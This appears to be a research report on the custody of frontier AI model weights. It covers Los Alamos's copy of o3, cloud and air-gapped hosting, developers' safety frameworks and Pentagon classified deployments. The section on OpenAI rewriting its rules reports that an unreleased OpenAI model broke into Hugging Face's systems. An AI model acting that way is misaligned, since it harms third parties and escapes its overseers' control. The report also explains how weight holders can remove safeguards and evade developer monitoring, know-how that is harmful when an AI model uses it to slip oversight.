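# Do government deliveries of frontier AI weights lead other customers to demand the same?

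## What does it mean to hand over a model's weights?

An AI developer can sell the use of a model while keeping the model itself, or it can give the customer a copy. Most customers get only the use. In May 2025, however, OpenAI took a copy of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in New Mexico. Giving one government a copy may make it harder to refuse others who want one, such as allied states, national cloud services and large companies. Whether it does depends partly on exactly what the customer receives, which official announcements often describe imprecisely.

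### The file and what its holder can do

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a modest amount of code for combining them. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, runs huge quantities of text through the model, and adjusts each weight slightly, over and over, until the model responds well. The finished weights contain everything the model learned, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

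RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, studied how to protect the weights of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. It put their size in the terabytes, relying on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Developers of closed models rarely publish the number of weights, and the largest current models may have well over a trillion. A two-terabyte file fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours.

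A model's weights cost far more to produce than to transfer, and whoever obtains the file pays only to run the model, not to train it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). These are 2024 figures for models now long out of date, but the size of the gap matters more than the exact amounts. According to RAND, the only other things needed to run the model are computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a skilled person might infer it from them.

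With hosted access, the model runs on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The customer sends text in and gets text back without receiving the weights. Whoever runs the service can refuse a request, close an account or replace the model with a newer one overnight. A customer that holds the weights can run the model without anyone's cooperation, at any time and for any purpose, even after the contract has lapsed. It can also retrain the model on its own data, adding skills or behaviors the developer never intended, and make as many copies as it can store.

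It can also take the safeguards off. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic, Claude's developer, trains the model to behave well, runs separate software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and makes users agree to a usage policy. The order came in a lawsuit Anthropic brought against the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) after the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

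Only the first of those layers is inside the file, and further training can undo it at a small fraction of the original cost. The monitoring software is a separate program that the holder can choose not to run. The usage policy remains only as a promise. The court called the policy governing the Pentagon's use of Claude "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

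A developer can ask a customer to return or delete a model's weights, but it can't verify that no copies remain. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a thief can take weights without anyone noticing, as the trade outlet SecurityWeek pointed out in its coverage of RAND's work. For the same reason, a customer that agrees to delete the model when its contract ends could keep a copy without the developer knowing. The developer can demand a signed certificate or send someone to watch technicians wipe the disks, but neither would reveal a second copy on a backup tape or a retrained version under another name. Most government laboratories would presumably keep their promise, but the developer would be taking their word for it. Once a copy gets onto the public internet, the developer can't recall it at all. RAND cites press reports of such leaks involving models from Meta in 2023 and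 the French developer Mistral in 2024, and counts at least one of the two models among the strongest of its day.

### Five levels of custody

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers, release them on the public internet, or choose one of several arrangements in between. These arrangements are easier to compare by custodian, meaning any organisation whose staff or systems hold a copy of the weights, whether or not it may use them. The developer always keeps the original, so the table describes the copy that serves the customer.

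| Level of custody | Who owns the hardware | Who administers it | Who can read the weights | Who can update or stop the model | Who sees how customers use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer's own servers | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| 2. Commercial cloud partner | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company's systems, and any staff it authorises | Cloud company, using new versions from the developer | Customer and, within limits, the cloud company |
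| 3. Isolated government cloud | Cloud company | Cloud company, usually through staff with security clearances | Cloud company's systems, and any staff it authorises | Cloud company and government agency; the developer only if the contract provides for it | Agency; the developer only if the contract provides for it |
| 4. Customer's own hardware | Customer | Customer | Customer if unsealed; nobody on site if sealed and the seal holds | Customer, using new versions from the developer | Customer |
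| 5. Public release | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Each holder, for its own copy | Each holder, for its own copy |

A developer can lose the ability to see how its model is used as early as level 2. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection* documentation, the developer sends AWS the model, and AWS makes a full copy inside accounts that its Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers. AWS also owns the machines, according to its *Security* guidance for a related product.

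Enforcing the developer's rules then falls largely to the cloud company. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review whatever the automated classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, it stores only the flagged traffic. AWS shares none of this with the developers, but it can cut off a customer who breaks the developers' terms. It also exempts some eligible customers from the storage requirement, with the exemption for the Claude models lasting until the end of 2026. So a bank using Claude through Bedrock already has a good deal of privacy from Anthropic, even though it has no copy of Claude.

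Level 3 is the same arrangement in a cloud region that is cut off from the public internet and run by a commercial provider for government work. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes an early example, in which the company put two of its Claude 3 models in an AWS marketplace for the US intelligence agencies. Who can monitor or stop the model at this level varies a lot between contracts.

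Anthropic has almost no access to Claude or control over it once the model is deployed in a secure government system. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log in to change or disable a running model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted much the same account in the parallel case. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The government version of Claude records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the software that produces them cannot intervene. Anthropic also cannot patch the model the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before it replaces the old one.

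This account is about as solid as public evidence on classified systems is likely to get. Anthropic had an obvious motive to play down its control, since the Pentagon was accusing it of seeking a veto over military operations. But the Pentagon had just as strong a motive to show that Anthropic did have control, and it backed away from its initial claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a very different deal. The classified deployment would be cloud-only, and OpenAI would run its own safety stack (the filters and monitors around a model), update the classifiers, and keep engineers with security clearances involved. The company said this arrangement would let it check independently that nobody crossed its red lines. This is OpenAI's own account of a system not yet deployed, published the day after it reached the agreement.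 If the system works as described, two models can run at the same level of custody for the same customer, even though only one developer can monitor how its model is used.

At level 4 the customer owns the machines and its own administrators run them, usually in the customer's own building (on-premises). If the weights are unsealed, an administrator can read and copy them like any other file. Sealed weights would stay encrypted even while the model runs, using hardware known as confidential computing. However, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that the commercial threat models for current chips leave out physical attacks, which are the kind the building's owner is best placed to try. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists a tamper-proof hardware module for weights among the things the field has yet to develop.

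Level 5 is the open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. Such models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). RAND observes that once a model is public, guarding a particular copy of it no longer has any value.

### Classified networks and air gaps

Classified networks are the separate computer networks on which governments handle secret information. The Pentagon assigns each cloud system it uses an "Impact Level" based on how sensitive the data on it may be. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified material. Impact Level 6 is for storing and processing information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their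 AI* (2026) calls Impact Level 7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". Impact Levels govern what data may go onto a system and are separate from the five levels of custody. A system at Impact Level 6, for example, can run on a cloud company's servers or on the government's own.

An air-gapped system has no network connection to outside systems, but it can extend beyond a single room. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, on how AI developers might protect their own most dangerous models from hostile states, describes an air-gapped network that could span several sites over encrypted links. Smaller "weight enclaves" inside the network hold the models. Because the weights are large files, a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would keep anyone from sending them out quickly. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would take about six months to send. Transfers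 too large for that limit would have to travel on encrypted drives.

An air gap keeps out the developer as well as outside spies. Without a connection, the developer cannot remotely collect usage data, adjust a filter or switch the model off, and every new version has to come in by an approved route. The gap protects much less against insiders, such as an administrator with a badge who could copy the weights onto a portable drive.

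### When does a government "have" the weights?

In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI "on the Department's classified networks", at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The announcement doesn't establish that the Pentagon now holds the eight companies' weights, because the servers on the department's networks may belong to a contractor. Four of the eight companies (AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) are large cloud providers. Breaking Defense reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the group as a mixture of open-source providers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies. The agreements could therefore involve custody at levels 3, 4 and 5.

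At level 3, a government already has much of what people mean by "having" a model. The agency can use it on secret data, keep its prompts from the developer and, under terms like Anthropic's, rule out a remote shutdown. But it does not control the file. A practical test of control is whether an agency employee could copy the weights to a drive without help from another company's staff. An employee could do this at level 4, where the weights are unsealed, but at level 3 would need help from the cloud company, which often already holds the same model for its commercial customers. Level 4 therefore makes the agency a new custodian of the weights.

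Some cases are hard to classify. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role was limited to providing the model to the Pentagon or to a primary defense contractor. That description fits a contractor's cloud and a military server equally well. The court also found that the Pentagon had been using Claude through Anthropic's partner platforms, which suggests level 3.

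The word "delivery" makes the confusion worse. AWS uses it for the moment when a developer passes a model to AWS, which is level 2. Michael used it for the Claude deployment that ran through partner platforms, when he wrote in a declaration quoted in Anthropic's brief of what the company could do "after delivery to DoW". In the rest of this report, delivery means level 4, a copy of the weights on hardware that the customer controls. This includes the o3 weights at Los Alamos, but Claude in a partner's classified cloud is still hosted access, even though nobody at Anthropic can see it or turn it off.

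## Did developers ever have a rule against giving weights to customers?

The worry about Los Alamos is that one delivery weakens a rule and makes the next delivery easier. That only makes sense if developers were already following a rule, and people who assume they were can mean several things by "rule".

The broadest version is a blanket norm, under which no customer ever holds a model's weights. A sealed-copy norm lets a customer keep the weights in its own building as long as nobody there can read them. A top-model norm lets customers have the weights, readable or not, of any model weaker than the best one the developer sells. The norm refers to the best model sold because leading developers usually have a stronger one that they haven't released, and if that one counted, almost no delivery could break the norm.

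A developer can keep either of the narrower norms while breaking the other. If it puts a sealed copy of its flagship in a customer's building, it breaks the top-model norm but keeps the sealed-copy norm. If it publishes a small, older model, it does the reverse. At minimum, a developer could commit to never giving a customer a readable copy of its best model, which both norms forbid.

### What the written policies cover

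Most large AI developers publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. A promise not to give weights to customers would most likely appear there.

Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, goes into the most detail about custody. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month as the Los Alamos delivery, and stayed in force until February 2026. It set a security standard and a deployment standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. To meet the security standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not state programs that target Anthropic specifically. Both standards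 also allowed Anthropic to run a model in a partner's environment if it documented how the model would still meet the criteria there.

Version 2.2 did not bar Anthropic from giving a customer the weights, but two passages would have made doing so harder to justify. In a footnote, Anthropic warned that its safeguards might be unable to pass their tests if it released a model's weights, because further training removes safeguards so easily. But the test applied to "generally accessible systems", and a copy in a locked government facility isn't one. The other passage let Anthropic give "trusted users" a version with reduced safeguards, provided that other controls gave equivalent assurance. Its examples were vetting, access controls, monitoring, log retention and incident response plans. Anthropic can vet a customer that holds the weights as easily as any other, but that customer would control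 the monitoring and the logs.

Anthropic's published security goals and controls are also aimed at thieves and disloyal staff, not at customers with signed contracts. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the first model to receive these protections, names keeping weights from being "illicitly obtained" as one goal. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists the controls it had planned, such as requiring several people to approve access to the weights and planting fake weight files to catch intruders.

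Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped most of the detailed criteria. The version that took effect that July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that nobody will become much more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using their products or by stealing their weights. At the highest level of capability, the argument should cover even teams backed by the most powerful states. Neither route covers a delivery, because the customer is no longer using the developer's product interface and hasn't stolen anything. These are also recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own. The most direct check on a delivery is a procedural requirement that a designated officer review major contracts, including "deployment partnerships", for consistency with the policy.

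OpenAI's documents are similar. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* was in effect when the company took o3 to Los Alamos. Under that framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject them.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It commits OpenAI to protecting weights against "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise", with measures such as encryption, approval by several people and inspections of the sites that host its models. These measures come under the heading "Protection of unreleased model weights". The framework has no separate rule for partners' data centres and none on giving weights to a customer.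 It ties safeguards to each model's "release and distribution strategy", which allows more than one strategy.

OpenAI would still have trouble reconciling a delivery of weights with the reasoning in its framework. It relies partly on classifiers, automated detection and human review to keep risk acceptable after a launch. For some risks, such as large-scale political manipulation, it considers monitoring more useful than testing the model beforehand. OpenAI could not count on any of these measures once a customer ran its own copy. The framework would then require OpenAI to reduce the risk in other ways or to judge that the customer posed little risk.

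The rules may change again. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that another might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Both are reasons to contain models more tightly, and a rule about who may receive copies would fit into the rewrite.

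The evaluation group METR has compared the frameworks of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes their shared security measures as ways to keep "unauthorized actors" from getting at the weights. A customer that has bought a copy is authorised by definition. A summary this general could miss a ban in one company's framework, but the companies' conduct makes such a ban unlikely. Meta has been releasing weights since February 2023, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026). xAI put Grok-1's weights online in March 2024, and Google sells Gemini for use in customers' own buildings.

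Even a written ban might not have constrained developers much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Phrases like "as appropriate" left many important decisions to the companies, and companies had weakened some commitments between versions without a clear justification. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If anything, the threat of a fine gives companies a reason to leave out promises they may later want to drop.

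The reluctance to hand over weights was therefore a practice that developers never promised to continue. It may still have been a strong practice, because the weights are a closed developer's most valuable asset, and a company has reason to keep them even without a safety policy. But a company that acts out of self-interest will accept a good enough offer, whether or not a competitor has gone first. This makes a precedent effect harder to detect. If OpenAI had waived a written rule for Los Alamos, other customers could have asked for the same waiver, and a later sale would look like a consequence. Without a rule, a later sale may only mean that somebody offered enough money.

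### Cloud companies already hold copies

Well before May 2025, leading developers were letting other companies hold their weights. AWS, for example, keeps copies for its Bedrock service. Amazon began investing in Anthropic in September 2023, and by November 2024 AWS had become Anthropic's "primary cloud and training partner", according to Grogan. Many of Claude's weights are presumably created on Amazon's machines.

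The number of copies of Claude's weights isn't public, but Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, tried to infer how widely they had spread from where cloud companies offered Claude. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), he concluded that the weights must be in many Amazon and Google data centres, and would now be in Microsoft's too, since it had just begun offering Claude. He thought these were mostly ordinary commercial sites without the precautions of a high-security government cloud. He argued that an executive at one of these companies could order a team to extract the weights, and Anthropic had promised in its policy to withstand corporate spies.

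Two Anthropic employees disagreed with Habryka in the replies, for different reasons. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applied the same protections in every cloud environment as anywhere else. Holden Karnofsky argued that the policy didn't cover the scenario. He counted people at a cloud company with authorised access to the weights as "insiders", and Anthropic's May 2025 revision of the policy had excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it promised to resist. Habryka replied that on this reading Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executives of rival companies and still comply, as long as they promised not to use them. Karnofsky acknowledged that his reading might be the unusual one and said he would push for clearer wording.

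Habryka seems right that most readers would not take "insiders" to mean another company's staff. For the question of a norm, it matters more that other companies' machines run the weights, which nobody in the exchange disputed. Karnofsky's reading also suggests how a developer can accept this. The developer treats the host as part of its own organisation for security purposes, so it sees the arrangement as adding a few trusted people, even though it looks to outsiders like handing over the weights.

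These arrangements are consistent with a blanket norm only if cloud companies don't count as customers. One can fairly argue that they don't, because Amazon hosts Claude mainly so that other people can pay to use it and depends on Anthropic for the next version, whereas a government laboratory wants a copy for its own work. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so Anthropic had already trusted direct competitors with its weights. By the time OpenAI delivered o3, there was already precedent for letting a large, well-guarded organisation keep a copy under contract.

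### Models for customers' own data centres

Google went further by selling a closed model for use on customers' premises, a plan it announced before the Los Alamos delivery. Shirodkar (2025), the head of Google Distributed Cloud, wrote on April 9 that the company would bring "Google's most capable models" to customers' own data centres. Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs on equipment outside Google's facilities, in installations from a single server to hundreds of racks. Customers could buy the necessary Nvidia systems through Google or another supplier.

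The air-gapped version went on general sale on August 27, 2025, while a version connected to Google was still in preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names three Singapore government agencies, the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and the cloud company Liquid C2 among the early customers. So at least one foreign government was adopting an on-premises version of a leading American model within about three months of the Los Alamos delivery.

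Google announced on-premises Gemini a month before OpenAI delivered anything, so the delivery itself did not set the precedent. OpenAI's plans for Los Alamos had been public since January 2025 and could in principle have influenced Google, but the commercial explanation is much simpler. Google already had an air-gapped platform, which the US government had approved for secret and top-secret work, but customers couldn't use Google's best product on it. Techzine's *Google brings Gemini to on-premises data centers with Distributed Cloud* points out that banks, hospitals and government agencies with strict rules about where their data may go had been stuck with open models.

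The two versions give the customer different amounts of control. The connected version runs on machines in the customer's data centre that Google manages, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* documentation. The customer houses the weights but doesn't administer the hardware, so this version falls somewhere between an isolated cloud and a true delivery. Cleared local personnel run the air-gapped version, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). If those people work for the customer, only a technical seal prevents them from copying the model. The air-gapped version therefore breaks the blanket norm, and whether it also breaks the sealed-copy norm depends on how good the seal is.

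Its effect on the top-model norm depends on which Gemini a customer receives and when. The marketing phrase "most capable models" doesn't identify a version. Since somebody has to carry each update across the air gap, a model that is the best at installation might no longer be the best six months later.

By April 2026, the custodian could also be a company other than Google or the organisation using the model. Cirrascale, which rents out computing power for AI, began offering Gemini from its own data centres, both connected and air-gapped, according to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026).

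Smaller developers had never followed any version of the norm. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both license models for customers to run on their own machines, and did so before May 2025. When Mistral released its flagship model, Mistral Large 2, in July 2024, it published the weights for research and required companies to buy a licence to host the model commercially. Licensees could read the weights file. Both companies trailed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and offering customers more control was one way to compete. If there is a norm, only a handful of leading closed developers follow it.

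Microsoft is harder to classify. Meinhardt and colleagues list its Sovereign Private Cloud among the products that can run without any connection to the provider's global cloud. Microsoft has a long partnership with OpenAI, but the listing doesn't establish that disconnected customers can run OpenAI's closed models. They could be running open-weight models, which need no permission from OpenAI. If closed OpenAI models do run there, customers have been receiving copies through Microsoft, and Los Alamos would look much less exceptional. Without evidence that they do, Microsoft's product doesn't count as an exception.

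OpenAI published its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. This was three months after the Los Alamos delivery, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the plan in March. Competition was the most likely motive. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that Grogan describes as matching or exceeding OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. The gpt-oss models were weaker than the best models OpenAI sold, and OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-5, which came out the same week.

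| Exception | Date | Blanket norm | Sealed-copy norm | Top-model norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta releases its models' weights | From February 2023 | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Cloud companies host closed models | By 2024 | Intact only if a cloud company isn't a customer | Intact on the same condition | Intact on the same condition |
| Mistral and Cohere license models for self-hosting | Before May 2025 | Broken | Broken | Broken |
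| Google sells Gemini for customers' data centres | Announced April 2025, on sale August 2025 | Broken | Intact if the seal holds | Depends on the version |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | Announced March 2025, released August 2025 | Broken | Broken | Intact |

Each of these practices or plans was public before o3 reached Los Alamos. Later sales of the same kind might still be partly due to the delivery, but showing this would require evidence that they went beyond what companies were already doing or planning.

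### The norm that remains

A defender of the norm can reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had still never given a customer a readable copy of their best model. On this view, cloud companies are suppliers, a sealed Gemini doesn't give the customer readable weights, and gpt-oss was not OpenAI's best model. Meta, Mistral and Cohere chose a different business model. A delivery of readable weights for a best model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would therefore be the first.

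There is decent evidence that the reluctance to give customers weights is real and outlasted the Los Alamos delivery. More than a year after that delivery, Meinhardt and colleagues found that OpenAI was selling foreign governments access to its models, not ownership. A partner country can get data centres on its soil and a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language, but it can't inspect or modify the underlying system. OpenAI has said that it does not aim to help countries own their models.

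Anthropic has also looked for ways to give customers more control without giving them the model. In September 2026 it announced that business customers could keep the activity data it uses to detect misuse in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. The system sends its alerts to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The arrangement followed work on what it would take to run frontier models inside the largest banks. Anthropic gave up a good deal of oversight by letting customers hold the logs and keys.

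The reply is weaker where it relies on the seal, because current chips don't protect against physical attacks. A developer that sells sealed copies is therefore trusting its customers as well as its hardware, though a sealed copy is harder to steal than a readable one and most customers wouldn't want to try. Sealed and unsealed deliveries therefore differ in degree, not in kind.

Still, if the Los Alamos delivery eroded any norm, it was most likely the narrow one. o3, released only in April 2025, was among the strongest models OpenAI sold. If the laboratory's administrators can read the weights file, OpenAI went further for a customer than any of the three leading closed developers is known to have gone before. Otherwise, the delivery was close to what Google had offered to sell anyone a month earlier.

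## What have governments received, and what do they gain by holding it?

Los Alamos is the clearest public case of a government body holding a leading closed model on its own machine. Most of the other American cases appear to be level 3, where a cloud company or contractor runs the model for the government on an isolated network. This makes it harder to isolate the benefits of holding the weights, because much of what officials praise comes from using a good model with secret data, whoever holds the weights.

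### The delivery to Los Alamos

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced their agreement on January 30, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. The o-series models reason at length before they answer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that Venado would move to a classified network, where researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories, would share it.

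In May 2025, OpenAI brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so somebody had to carry the file in. Joshua Keating wrote the article in April 2026 after visiting the laboratory that January.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that Venado was running o3 for national security research. Venado was then the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. It dates from 2024 and has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine a graphics processor with a conventional one, plus 920 chips with only conventional processors.

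Vox and Los Alamos National Laboratory give slightly different dates for Venado's move to a secure network. In Vox's account, the system served many kinds of research until the move in August. But the laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), published on May 15, already described the machine as moving to a classified network, and the August announcement put the move "earlier this year", which would be an odd way to describe something that had happened that month. Most likely the move began around the time OpenAI delivered the weights, and August was when the classified service opened or when the laboratory made it public. In that case, o3 may have done little unclassified work at Los Alamos, and Venado did most of the broad scientific research in its first year, before o3 arrived. The laboratory controlled the machine throughout, so the level of custody is the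 same in either account.

That level is 4, though the people who handle the file are mostly contractor employees at a government site. The contractor Triad National Security manages Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The public statements describe one copy on a shared machine, so the delivery created three groups of users but, as far as is publicly known, only one new custodian.

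Most of the terms are secret. Neither side has said whether the weights are sealed, how long the licence lasts, whether the laboratory may retrain the model or whether OpenAI can demand it back. OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" for the nuclear work, along with safety advice from researchers with security clearances. This implies that OpenAI has some say over what the laboratories do with o3. But because the network is closed, OpenAI would presumably learn of a new use only if the laboratory told it. Microsoft's part in the installation is also unclear.

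The laboratory's copy was already not OpenAI's newest model when the laboratory announced it, because GPT-5 had come out three weeks earlier. There is no public sign of a replacement. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), an August factsheet from its government affairs office, still lists Venado as the laboratory's AI supercomputer and mentions no newer OpenAI model. This is weak evidence, because a short factsheet written to win funding might not mention an upgrade, and the laboratory might not announce one.

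NNSA (2026) said in July that two new AI supercomputers, Mission and Vision, would be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028, later than the summer 2026 debut Vox had expected. Only a first server would arrive that summer, for testing. NNSA didn't say which AI models the machines would run.

The delivery to Los Alamos may not have been the first. In a court filing quoted by longform.social, Anthropic described itself as the first frontier developer to evaluate a model with the Energy Department in a Top Secret environment, in 2024. If that environment was one of the department's own computers rather than a cloud company's top-secret region, a frontier model's weights reached government hardware before o3's did. Los Alamos's claim to a first covers only OpenAI's reasoning models on a government machine like Venado, so it is consistent with either possibility.

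### Claude and the Pentagon's classified networks

The military's use of Claude began with a partnership in November 2024, when Anthropic joined AWS and Palantir, a contractor that makes data-analysis software, to offer its models to defense and intelligence agencies, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, in March 2025. Anthropic announced the models that June and said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed them (The Washington Times, 2025). So a frontier model was being used on classified material about two months before the briefcases arrived at Los Alamos.

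The evidence on hosting points to level 3. Scientific American describes Claude as operating inside Palantir's systems on classified networks. WIRED reported in *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) that Anthropic could update the model only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, AWS. AWS would probably not need to approve updates if the Pentagon ran the machines itself.

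By March 2026, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The copy of o3 at Los Alamos doesn't contradict this, because the lab belongs to the Energy Department. If that report was right, the Pentagon relied on a frontier model for its most sensitive work without having one of its own.

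The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over limits on how it could use Claude and turned to other suppliers. The War Department's May 2026 announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. The companies are to "provide resources to deploy their capabilities" on the secret and top-secret networks. The department did not name the hosts or models, or give any dates.

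The companies have disclosed a little about this. Oracle (2026) announced its agreement as a deployment on "Classified Cloud Networks", which suggests level 3, and OpenAI had already described its classified deployment as cloud-only. AWS and Microsoft both run isolated clouds for the US government and presumably use them here. Google might use its cloud or supply the air-gapped version of Gemini, which it also sells. Nvidia publishes open-weight models, and Reflection is a start-up built around them, so the military could keep copies of those without either company making an exception. SpaceX, whose AI arm makes Grok, hasn't said where its model runs.

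Some of these models were in use by September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of its classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael also said that users of Maven, a military intelligence system that runs on Palantir's software, had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them better. Here too, the military uses the model through a contractor's platform.

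Reporting on the contracts has not yet established who holds the model weights. In September 2026 The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing the government. They cover deals signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. In The Intercept's summary, the companies agreed to provide "access" to their best models, which suggests hosting but is too vague to confirm it. Only one of the documents concerns a classified deployment, which is OpenAI's. An amendment from February 2026 commits OpenAI to placing its engineers alongside military staff, including in combatant commands. The government blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight". The Intercept quotes nothing on who hosts the models, whether the Pentagon may keep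 a copy or what happens to any copy when the contract ends.

Google's sale of Gemini to Singapore government agencies counts as a delivery only if an agency took the air-gapped version and runs it with its own staff.

| Case | Date | Who runs the hardware | Level | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department evaluates an Anthropic model | 2024 | Undisclosed | 3 or 4 | Where the model ran and what happened to the copy |
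| Claude Gov at the Pentagon | From March 2025 | AWS, by the best evidence | 3 | Whether every user had the same arrangement |
| o3 on Venado | Delivered May 2025 | Los Alamos | 4 | Whether the weights are sealed; licence terms |
| Gemini for Singapore agencies | 2025 | Google or local staff | 3 to 4 | Which version each agency took |
| OpenAI on Pentagon classified networks | Agreed February 2026 | A cloud company | 3 | Oversight terms |
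| AWS, Microsoft and Oracle agreements | May 2026 | Presumably the companies | 3 | Which models they host |
| Google and SpaceX agreements | May 2026 | Undisclosed | 3 or 4 | Almost everything |
| Nvidia and Reflection agreements | May 2026 | Undisclosed | 5, if the weights are public | Which models |

### Working on data that can't leave the site

The best argument for delivering weights is that some data can't be sent to a model hosted elsewhere. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and weapons scientists now depend on those results, and on simulations, to judge whether aging warheads still work. Because o3 runs on Venado, they can use it on this material without sending any of it outside the laboratory. The laboratory's examples of uses include studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Mike Lang, who directs its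 National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI might also help design explosives that are safer to handle and parts that are cheaper to make.

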